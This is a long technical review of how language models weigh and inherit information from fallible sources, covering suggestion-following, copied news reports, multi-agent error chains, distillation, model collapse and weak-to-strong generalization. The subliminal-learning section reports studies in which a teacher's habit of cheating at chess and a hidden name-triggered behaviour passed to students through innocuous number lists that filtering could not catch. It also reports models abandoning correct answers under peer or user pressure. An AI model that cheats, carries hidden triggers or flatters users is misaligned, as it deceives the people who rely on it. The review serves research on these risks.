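The receivers in these trials had no information about the source's usual mistakes, so the results don't show that they ignored it. Before seeing any suggestion, they also favored the wrong answer over the right one on at least 77% of the questions, so they would have made many of the accepted mistakes anyway. In these cases, the suggestion does harm mainly by raising the receiver's confidence in a wrong answer.

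### Why the same advice helps one model and harms another

A wrong suggestion can make a weak model more accurate. On arithmetic questions that a model almost never got right alone, showing it a wrong number close to the answer raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. This may be because the suggestion also made the model more likely to answer with nearby numbers, including the correct one. But on questions that a model usually got right, the same kind of suggestion cut its accuracy from 76% to 22%.

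Whether to consult a source therefore depends on the receiver as well as the source. Let *G* be the receiver's accuracy alone, *A* its accuracy when shown a right answer, and *B* its accuracy when shown a wrong one. Consulting a source that is right with probability *r* gives an accuracy of *rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*, which is higher than *G* if

*r* > (*G* − *B*)/(*A* − *B*).

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 76% to 22%, as noted above. If right ones would raise it to 97%, the source must be right at least 72% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall. For the weak receiver, the threshold is negative, so even a source that is always slightly wrong helps. By Good's theorem, a Bayesian with correct beliefs about the source would need no such threshold. The threshold exists because these models couldn't discount suggestions properly.

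An agent should ideally consult a fallible source only on questions it finds hard, but Kawada and Kellis estimate that always consulting a source that is right 80% of the time would be better than never consulting it. On questions of middling difficulty, a model that always consulted the source would be at most 9.5 percentage points less accurate than under the ideal policy, while one that never did would be 18 to 35 points less accurate.

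### Using answers that a model can tell are wrong

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Kawada and Kellis used a standard puzzle with this property, in which a model must set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. To check a proposed solution, the model only has to go through the conditions one by one.

The researchers asked 12 models to solve such puzzles and showed them a solution that broke at least one condition. The models adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model whether the same solution was valid. With space to work it out, 11 of the 12 rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions. Qwen3 32B rejected all of them, though it had adopted all of them when asked to solve the puzzles.

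These rejection rates exaggerate how well the models can check solutions, because a model that calls everything invalid would also reject every bad solution. When they had to give a one-word verdict, ten of the models were no better than chance at telling good solutions from bad ones. Most of them did have some ability to check, though. When judging one condition at a time, 11 models had an average accuracy of 67% to 100% across the two kinds of case.

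The models seem to have used this ability very little. In similar tests on physics and biology, ten of the 12 typically spent no more than 33 of the 4,096 tokens available for reasoning. Gemma 4 31B, the exception, adopted 45% of wrong suggestions in the third of trials where it reasoned least and 21% in the third where it reasoned most.

In the same study, a Llama model's internal activity contained information about whether a suggestion was valid, but strengthening or weakening that signal barely changed the model's answer. The same kind of change did affect a Gemma model's answer. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a model has checked an answer just because it can. It would be safer to request the check separately and have ordinary code discard any answer that fails.

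### Six reports from two sources

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether models can weigh dependent reports correctly when they have all the necessary information. In each case, two independent sources gave three reports apiece on a yes-or-no question, and any single report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated the prior probability, which reports shared a source, and how strongly a source's reports depended on each other. The researchers could therefore calculate the exact posterior for all 2,976 cases.

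When a source's three reports agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, but as only one if the errors are perfectly correlated. The table shows the exact weights, the weights one model used, and the correct probability of "yes" when all six reports are "yes" and the prior is 50%.

| Correlation within a source | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight used by Claude Haiku 5.5 | Correct probability if all six say "yes" |
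|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 78% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in all but three of their nearly 6,000 answers. Haiku overcounted the evidence at every level. With perfectly correlated reports, its weight of 2.9 would turn the correct 78% into about 97%. GPT-6 Luna instead repeated the prior in more than half of its answers. Opus and Sol had reasoning on at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna had it off. Reasoning may therefore partly explain the gap between the two pairs, as in the protein worlds.

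The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. When the reports were independent, this instruction discarded two-thirds of the evidence. Opus and Sol followed it exactly, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose from almost zero to 0.044, or a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction also made Haiku less accurate when the correlation was 0 or 0.3, but more accurate at 0.6 and 1, where its overcounting was a bigger problem.

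When the reports were independent, Luna's answers moved away from the prior and, on average, closer to the truth, even though it rarely followed the instruction. A developer therefore can't judge such an instruction by how well a model follows it.

Taking the majority view of each source's three reports would have been a better rule, with less than half the squared error when the reports are independent. A milder note also did almost no harm to any of the four models. It said that copies add nothing and that other reports from the same source may add something, and it warned against counting too much or too little. But it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did when the reports were perfectly correlated.

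These results show that the best models can do the calculation when the prompt describes the dependence, but not that a model can work out the dependence for itself. In a smaller exploratory test, the prompt replaced the exact correlation with one of four verbal levels. Opus and Sol still responded sensibly to the level, but they matched the exact posterior in only 319 and 435 of 998 cases, instead of all 998. They could hardly have done better without the numbers needed to calculate the posterior.

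### Reprinted news stories

On the web, a receiver usually has to infer which reports share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 news articles and found that 19% had a near-copy from another outlet.

They then showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people, and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no other knowledge of these people, so accepting a claim could be reasonable. They tested whether seeing identical reports under different outlets' names made the models more confident in a claim. In one version, they added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

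| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A receiver that knows three reports are copies of one story should believe them exactly as much as a single report. None of the models did this. The two smaller ones were far more likely to believe three copies than one report, and a note saying that the reports were copies made no clear difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report, but with the note it accepted no claims, including true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story, not as information about the number of sources.

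Both smaller models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so they weren't simply counting reports. Different outlet names mattered a good deal. When the three copies all came from one outlet, Llama's acceptance fell from 71% to 0% and phi4's from 90% to 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording and accepted every claim that appeared in three different phrasings. Such phrasings are poor evidence of independent reporting, because a language model can produce them in seconds.

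Shao and colleagues' best models did much better than this, but they were newer and the prompt gave them exact numbers. Neither study can show how much each difference mattered. Shao and colleagues also cite work by Krishna and colleagues on medical evidence, in which language models gave too much weight to several papers from one trial even when they could recognise that the papers shared an origin.

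### Good and bad changes of mind

A model shown other models' answers can fail by never changing its own, so that it learns nothing from them, or by always adopting theirs, so that it copies their mistakes. Two studies measured both failures by giving models correct advice when their first answer was wrong and incorrect advice when it was right.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. In separate tests, Nee and colleagues had a single user suggest an answer to each of ten models. The table gives some of the results.

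| Advice from | Receiver | Abandoned a right answer after wrong advice | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six peers who agree | Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 98% |
| Six peers who agree | Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 59% |
| Six peers who agree | Gemma 2 9B | 18% | 5% |
| One user | SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% |
| One user | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48% | 100% |
| One user | GPT-4o | 8% | 80% |
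| One user | GPT-4o mini | 4% | 32% |

A large gap between the last two columns means that the receiver can tell good advice from bad. GPT-4o had the largest gap in Nee and colleagues' study. SmolLM3 did whatever the user suggested, so its perfect record of accepting corrections doesn't show good judgement. Pal and colleagues found another sign of poor judgement in Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of factual questions, the more confident the model had been in its answer, as measured by token probability, the more often it tended to abandon that answer when a user said it was wrong.

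Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when shown a mixed group of peers, and 62.9% when shown six wrong peers. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with a mixed group, and 51.5% with six right peers.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair. In the mixed group, three of the six peers already gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Making all six right therefore added only three votes for the right answer, while making all six wrong removed those three votes and put all six peers behind one wrong answer. The questions a model first got wrong were also probably harder, as the researchers acknowledge.

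Giving in to six peers can be the right choice. Suppose a receiver is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and six independent peers, each right 60% of the time, all disagree with it. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's answer is 17% likely to be right, so it should switch. If the six are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the receiver's answer is 61% likely to be right, so it should keep it. The prompts in this study gave no information about the peers' track records or independence, so the models had little basis for judging which case applied.

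The models sometimes changed their answers for reasons unrelated to evidence. They changed 25% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure. When one peer in a mixed group had a title such as "team leader", the models abandoned right answers more often, 20.6% of the time instead of 15.6%, and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones.

### Wrong messages in a chain of agents

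In many systems, one agent writes a draft and another reviews it using its own documents or data. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with five receiving agents and five question sets. Each receiving agent answered with and without the first agent's message, while its other evidence stayed the same.

Receivers could usually find the right answer from their own evidence in 2,667 cases, but the message made them give a wrong one in 297 of these (11%). The rate reached 32% for one combination of receiver and question set. The researchers examined 82 of these failures, and in 77 the receiver had adopted the exact wrong answer in the message. In a related test, they reversed the message's conclusion but kept most of its text, and the receivers' answers tended to follow the new conclusion.

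Having a second attempt doesn't explain these failures. On a database-query task, GPT-4o mini abandoned 17 correct answers after reading the message, but only two when it tried again without the message.

Messages also corrected many answers that the receiver would otherwise have got wrong. When the receiver had good evidence of its own, messages corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. Better upstream models made fewer mistakes for the receiver to copy, but a wrong message could still override a right answer.

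### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Answering first.** Models that commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's can still be misled. In Gong and colleagues' tests on four sets of questions, the receivers answered first and still followed wrong messages. Qu's and Nee's models had also answered first. A program can prevent one model's answer from influencing another's by saving the first answers and combining them with a pooling rule. Tiwari and colleagues' finding that models added less information once they had seen an existing forecast supports this approach. The protection is lost if a model can replace its first answer after seeing the others.

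**Instructions and extra reasoning.** In Gong and colleagues' study, telling the receiver to put its own evidence first made no difference, and neither did labelling the message as unverified tool output. Step-by-step reasoning modestly reduced the harm in two of the four models they tested, but increased it in another. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step reasoning helped only when all the peers were wrong. Asking the model to reflect made it less willing to change its answer, even when the change would have been right. Gong and colleagues found that telling the receiver where the mistake in a message was improved accuracy more than a general warning did, although a system that already knows where the mistake is has solved most of the problem.

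**Removing doubtful messages.** In Gong and colleagues' tests, deleting wrong messages and having the receiver answer again raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, but deleting right ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. If deletion gains 10.9 points when the message is wrong and loses 20.7 when it is right, it raises accuracy overall only when more than 20.7/(10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%, of the deleted messages are wrong. For one of the question sets, the required share was 94%, which would take a very good detector of wrong messages.

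Metales and colleagues had more success with a program that showed the model only one report from each group of copies. They inserted false claims into a collection of about 15,000 real articles. When phi4 saw all the reports, it accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. When it saw one report per group, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by copying and 14% of those in articles that a language model had reworded. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved similarly at rejecting false claims, but its acceptance of true ones fell by 10 points.

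To find the reworded copies, the program treated a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, dates and figures were missing from the earlier one. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. Comparing the wording alone caught none of the rewrites. The check works here because real articles contain specific details, unlike the ready-made explanations in Bara's memo experiment. It recognised only 17% of the articles that reporters wrote themselves from a shared source, probably because reporters usually add new details.

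The program also can't help if two sources agree on a false story without copying each other. Still, the evidence is better for removing copies than for source notes, because removal doesn't depend on the model interpreting a note correctly.

**Credibility weights.** In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that debate often made answers more accurate but made the final answer's token probability a worse guide to whether it was right. Its method instead averages the agents' confidence over the whole debate. When an agent revises its answer, its new confidence gets more weight if the agents it read were confident.

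With Llama 4 Scout, the new method scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 63% for the best existing method. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 74% and 65%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from averaging over the whole debate, and the rest came from the credibility weights. Using the scores to choose between answers raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on some tasks.

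These weights depend on the agents' confidence, not on whether their earlier answers were right. If several agents confidently make the same mistake, the method will treat them as credible. Weights based on past accuracy don't depend on confidence, and such weights made Nee and colleagues' combined answers more accurate than a simple vote. However, they require a set of similar questions with known answers.

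## Taking over flaws by training on another model's outputs

If developers train a model on another model's wrong answer, the error can affect every later conversation, whereas a wrong answer in a prompt affects only one. Researchers call the model that produces the outputs the teacher and the model trained on them the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, often because the student is smaller and cheaper to run.

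### What distillation copies

During distillation, a program adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's. If *p*_T and *p*_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to output *v* for input *x*, a common choice is

loss = Σᵥ *p*_T(*v* | *x*) × ln[*p*_T(*v* | *x*)/*p*_S(*v* | *x*)].

The loss is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this loss in some experiments and a version with the two models swapped in others. Both losses are lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A student that sees only answers sampled from the teacher learns less from each example, but it moves towards the same probabilities.

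The formula has no likelihood for the teacher's forecasts, so the student's update doesn't depend on how often the teacher is right. For a yes-or-no question, each training step moves the student's log-odds in proportion to *p*_T − *p*_S. If a student gives a flood a 30% chance and trains on the flood model whose "50%" forecasts preceded floods only 40% of the time, the student moves towards 50%. It would do the same if the model's record were perfect or worthless. The Bayesian receiver that started at 30% moved to 53% because of the model's record, and it would have stayed at 30% if the record had shown no skill.

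Developers can partly make up for this by correcting the labels first, such as by replacing every "50%" with "40%". This fixes only the errors visible in the record, and the student copies the rest. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a linear student trained on at least as many examples as each example has inputs learns to copy a linear teacher perfectly, including its mistakes.

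### Random and systematic errors

The harm from a teacher model's mistakes depends on their pattern. Suppose a teacher labels past weeks "flood" or "no flood", 20% of its labels are wrong, and the student model's inputs contain enough information to tell the two kinds of week apart.

If the errors are random, 80% of the labels for weeks with the signs of a flood are still "flood". The student learns to give a flood a probability of 80% in those weeks. Its confidence is too low, but the answer it gives the highest probability is always right, even though some of the teacher's labels are wrong. With only 11 labels for the same signs, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time.

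Now suppose the teacher is wrong about every week with melting snow, and these make up 20% of all weeks. The labels for those weeks are consistent, so the student learns the wrong answer and becomes confident in it. More labels from this teacher make things worse. The teacher is 80% accurate in both cases, but the student ends up 100% accurate in the first and 80% in the second.

A student can't learn this exception if its inputs don't show which weeks had melting snow. If those weeks are otherwise like the rest, the errors are effectively random given its inputs, and the student averages them out. A student therefore copies the mistakes it can predict from its own inputs.

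### Estimating the teachers' errors

Developers who know how a teacher errs can build this into the loss. The student gives its probability for each true answer, the teacher's confusion matrix converts these into probabilities for each label, and the loss compares the result with the actual labels. For the teacher with random errors, a student that gives a flood probability *p* should expect the label "flood" with probability

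0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

If 80% of the labels are "flood", the best fit is *p* = 1, so the student now learns the right confidence too. The teacher that fails on melting snow needs a separate matrix for those weeks, and people would have to check some of its labels to know that.

A confusion matrix normally requires known outcomes, but a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates one for each teacher from several teachers' labels alone. As *AGORA* (2026) sets it out, every item belongs to a hidden class, and the method looks for the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make the observed labels most probable. It usually works like this:

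1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each teacher's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

The earlier calculation of a source's accuracy from agreement needed the receiver's own accuracy. With three teachers, the rates of agreement are enough. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions, make conditionally independent errors, and are equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. If *a* is a teacher's accuracy, let *b* = 2*a* − 1. For any two teachers,

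2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = *b*₁*b*₂.

Suppose the first and second teachers agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *b*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so *b*₁ is 0.8 and the first teacher is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. It assumes that the teachers are right more often than not, because teachers who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree just as often.

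The method fails when the teachers' errors are correlated. Suppose one teacher is right 90% of the time, and the other two are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. The good teacher agrees with each copy on 66% of questions, and the copies always agree with each other. The same equations imply that the copies are 100% accurate and the good teacher only 66%. A student trained on the resulting labels would learn every mistake the copies make.

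Real language models aren't usually exact copies, but they often share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tried the method on panels of language models. The method did worse than a majority vote on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and on three of the four datasets the best single model beat every tested way of combining the models. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that most later versions of the method still assume conditional independence given hidden variables, such as each question's difficulty. It instead models the dependence between judges directly.

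A small number of checked answers may be more useful than a more elaborate model. The two copies would get about 70 of 100 checked questions right, which is enough to show that they can be wrong.

### Repeated training on model outputs

A student model can become the teacher of the next model. If this continues over many generations, errors can build up, a problem researchers call model collapse.

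The simplest example uses a bell curve. Suppose someone measures a river's height 100 times, fits a curve to the measurements and then deletes them. The next model sees only 100 heights drawn at random from that curve, fits its own curve to them, and so on. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's mean. That mean is always closer to the sample, in this sense, than the true mean is, so the estimate is too low on average by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.99 for 100 samples. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

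0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of the original. Most chains do worse than this. About half end with less than 13% of the original variance, and a few with unusually high variance raise the average.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* makes the variance estimate correct on average but doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Random percentage changes that average zero still reduce the variance over time, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The curve also drifts, because each new mean differs a little from the last. After 100 generations, the expected squared error of the mean equals the original variance.

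The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, *n*. Rare things disappear first. In Suresh and colleagues' model of word frequencies, a word that appeared λ times in the original text survives *k* generations with a probability of at least about 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). After 100 generations, a word that first appeared 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, but for one that appeared ten times the lower bound is only about 9.5%.

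Shumailov and colleagues brought model collapse to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In a 2023 version, they trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text and then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the later models' error on real text rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also generated text that the first model would never have produced. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in the literature. Some researchers count any increase in error, while others count only an increase without limit.

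In these experiments, each generation's data replaced the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the earlier data, including the original, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. Error rose from one generation to the next when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The models still got worse, though more slowly, when ever larger synthetic datasets replaced the old data, so the amount of data didn't fully explain the difference. For a model that generated images of faces, error rose even when the data accumulated, but much more slowly than with replacement.

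The river example helps explain the difference. If old data stay in the pool and each generation adds 100 samples, the samples from generation *t* make up only 1/*t* of it. Their random error therefore adds at most 1/*t*² as much to the mean's error variance as the first generation's did. The total is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64

times the error variance of the original 100 measurements, however many generations follow. With replacement, it would be 100 times as large after 100 generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear models.

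Although the damage is limited, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data still produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. The generated samples contain no new information about the river, so the error never falls to zero.

Real training sets also gain new human data, usually mixed with generated text that nobody can reliably identify. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove for bell curves that, in this case, any fixed share of fresh real data, however small, is enough for the estimates to converge on the truth. The share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly.

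Convergence can be extremely slow, though. The estimated mean improves at the normal rate if less than half of each new batch is generated, and more slowly if more than half is. In the river example, if 90% of each batch is generated, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as much data, compared with ten times as much if all the data is real. Turgeman and Tirer therefore still recommend detecting and removing generated data.

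Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, so a model can collapse even if its error stays bounded. I think the evidence is now against a runaway decline as long as developers retain their old data and keep collecting real data. A loss of rare cases is more plausible, and average scores can hide it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), training Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data tended to reinforce the mathematical skills it was already good at and weaken the others.

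### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed any reply that contained anything else. A student trained on these numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

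van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to other traits. Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, and it did barely better than chance. Filtering the data for suspicious content is therefore unlikely to help.

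Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights and that training then moved the teacher's weights by a small step Δ. For any input the student trains on, let *J* be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One small step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

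Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's step, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's step improved its performance on some task, or increased its preference for owls, the student's step will tend to do the same. If the two models had started with different weights, most of the difference between their outputs would come from that instead of from Δ, and the argument would fail.

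The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides one output for each digit, the network had three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits without having trained on any, compared with 10% for guessing. At each step, they compared the change in the student's weights with the direction that would most improve its digit recognition. The overlap was tiny but positive on 78% of steps. When they removed it, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it still matched the meaningless outputs just as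 well.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Undoing this shift in the student removed more than half of the effect on its preferences. Models represent ideas differently, so the direction that represents cats in one model may not represent anything in another.

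A shared starting model matters a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small models and counted the runs in which the student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
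| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

In some of these models, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. Replacing a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect was also sensitive to the system prompt. One group of student models, trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without it.

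Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) reject the claim that LoRA causes the effect. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student named the cat 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA setting and 3% of the time with full training. But full training also passed on the preference when there was far more data, and other methods that limit how much a model can change strengthened the effect too. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA.

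The traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a habit of cheating in a chess environment, then trained students built from the same model on number lists the teacher had written. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and its students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. Useful skills also passed on. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but this skill did not pass from Qwen to a Nemotron model.

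Dubiński and colleagues chose settings that strengthened the effect, so these figures don't show how common it is in ordinary training. Still, the effect is strongest when developers train a new version of a model on the outputs of an older one, which they often do. Preference labels may also have this effect. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge biased towards a particular animal only chose between answers, and students that trained on its choices shifted towards that animal, though not consistently for every animal. The safest precaution is probably to find out which model produced the data and avoid a teacher with known flaws, especially if it shares a base model with the student.

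### Students that outperform their teachers

So far the student has done best by copying its teacher's good answers and averaging out random mistakes. Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a student can also do better than a teacher whose mistakes aren't random. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it outperformed that model on a range of language tasks. They called this weak-to-strong generalization.

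They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher)/(strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, a stronger student model scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, and the same model scores 90% after training on true labels instead, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

This gain is consistent with the limit on what copies of one source can reveal, because the strong model already has knowledge from pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the gain as weak labels drawing out that knowledge. The gain can occur even if developers freeze the strong model's internal representations and train only a simple layer on top. A bell curve fitted to another curve's samples has no other source of information, so it can only lose information.

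The student must also fail to copy the teacher exactly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that this can happen even when teacher and student are the same kind of linear model. A student trained on few enough examples can't reproduce all the teacher's quirks, which can make it more accurate than the teacher. With enough examples, a linear student becomes a perfect copy, as described above, so more labels from a weak teacher can make a student worse.

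A teacher's systematic errors limit how much its student can improve. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under their assumptions a pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the weak teacher's bias. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that, in the simple models it analyses, a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. This is always possible if the teacher is poorly tuned and its error comes mostly from random variation, but only in some settings if the error is mostly bias.

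Developers can make a student less likely to take over its teacher's flaws by choosing which of the teacher's labels to use. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from a weak teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels is correct, then trains a strong student only on the labels that the network predicts are correct. Each student can then teach a stronger one, and in the paper's experiments such a chain did better than training the strongest model directly on the weakest model's labels. In the flood example, a filter like this could remove the labels for weeks with melting snow, but only if the teacher's internal activity differs when it is wrong. Otherwise, someone still has to check the labels against what the river did.

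## Human reliance on algorithmic advice, and the same tests run on language models

Unlike a student model learning from its teacher's outputs, people can weigh advice before they use it. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how people do this, and researchers have recently run several of the same experiments on language models.

### The weight of advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the final estimate covers:

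weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Suppose a person first estimates that a river will rise by 100 cm, receives advice of 140 cm, and settles on 112 cm. The weight of advice is the 12 cm shift divided by the 40 cm gap, or 0.3. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically give another person's advice a weight of 0.3 to 0.35.

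Researchers often conclude from this that people use advice too little, because a weight of 0.5 would make their estimates more accurate. That benchmark applies when two judges are equally accurate and make independent errors. Averaging their estimates then halves the expected squared error of a single judge, while a weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of its original value, so the usual caution loses fairly little accuracy.

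The best weight on advice depends on the adviser. If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for dependent sources gives a weight of 1. When two equally accurate judges share some of their errors, the best weight is still 0.5, but averaging reduces error less than it would if their errors were independent.

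The measure works better for quantities than for probabilities. Suppose the base rate is 50%, and separate evidence leads one forecaster to 60% and another to 80%. The multiplicative rule combines these forecasts into 86%. A receiver that started at 60% should give the 80% forecast a weight of about 1.3, and one that started at 80% should give the 60% forecast a weight of about −0.3. Many researchers replace values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, so they would record these correct updates as full acceptance and complete neglect.

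### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to prefer a person's forecasts to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how MBA students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to have their bonus depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

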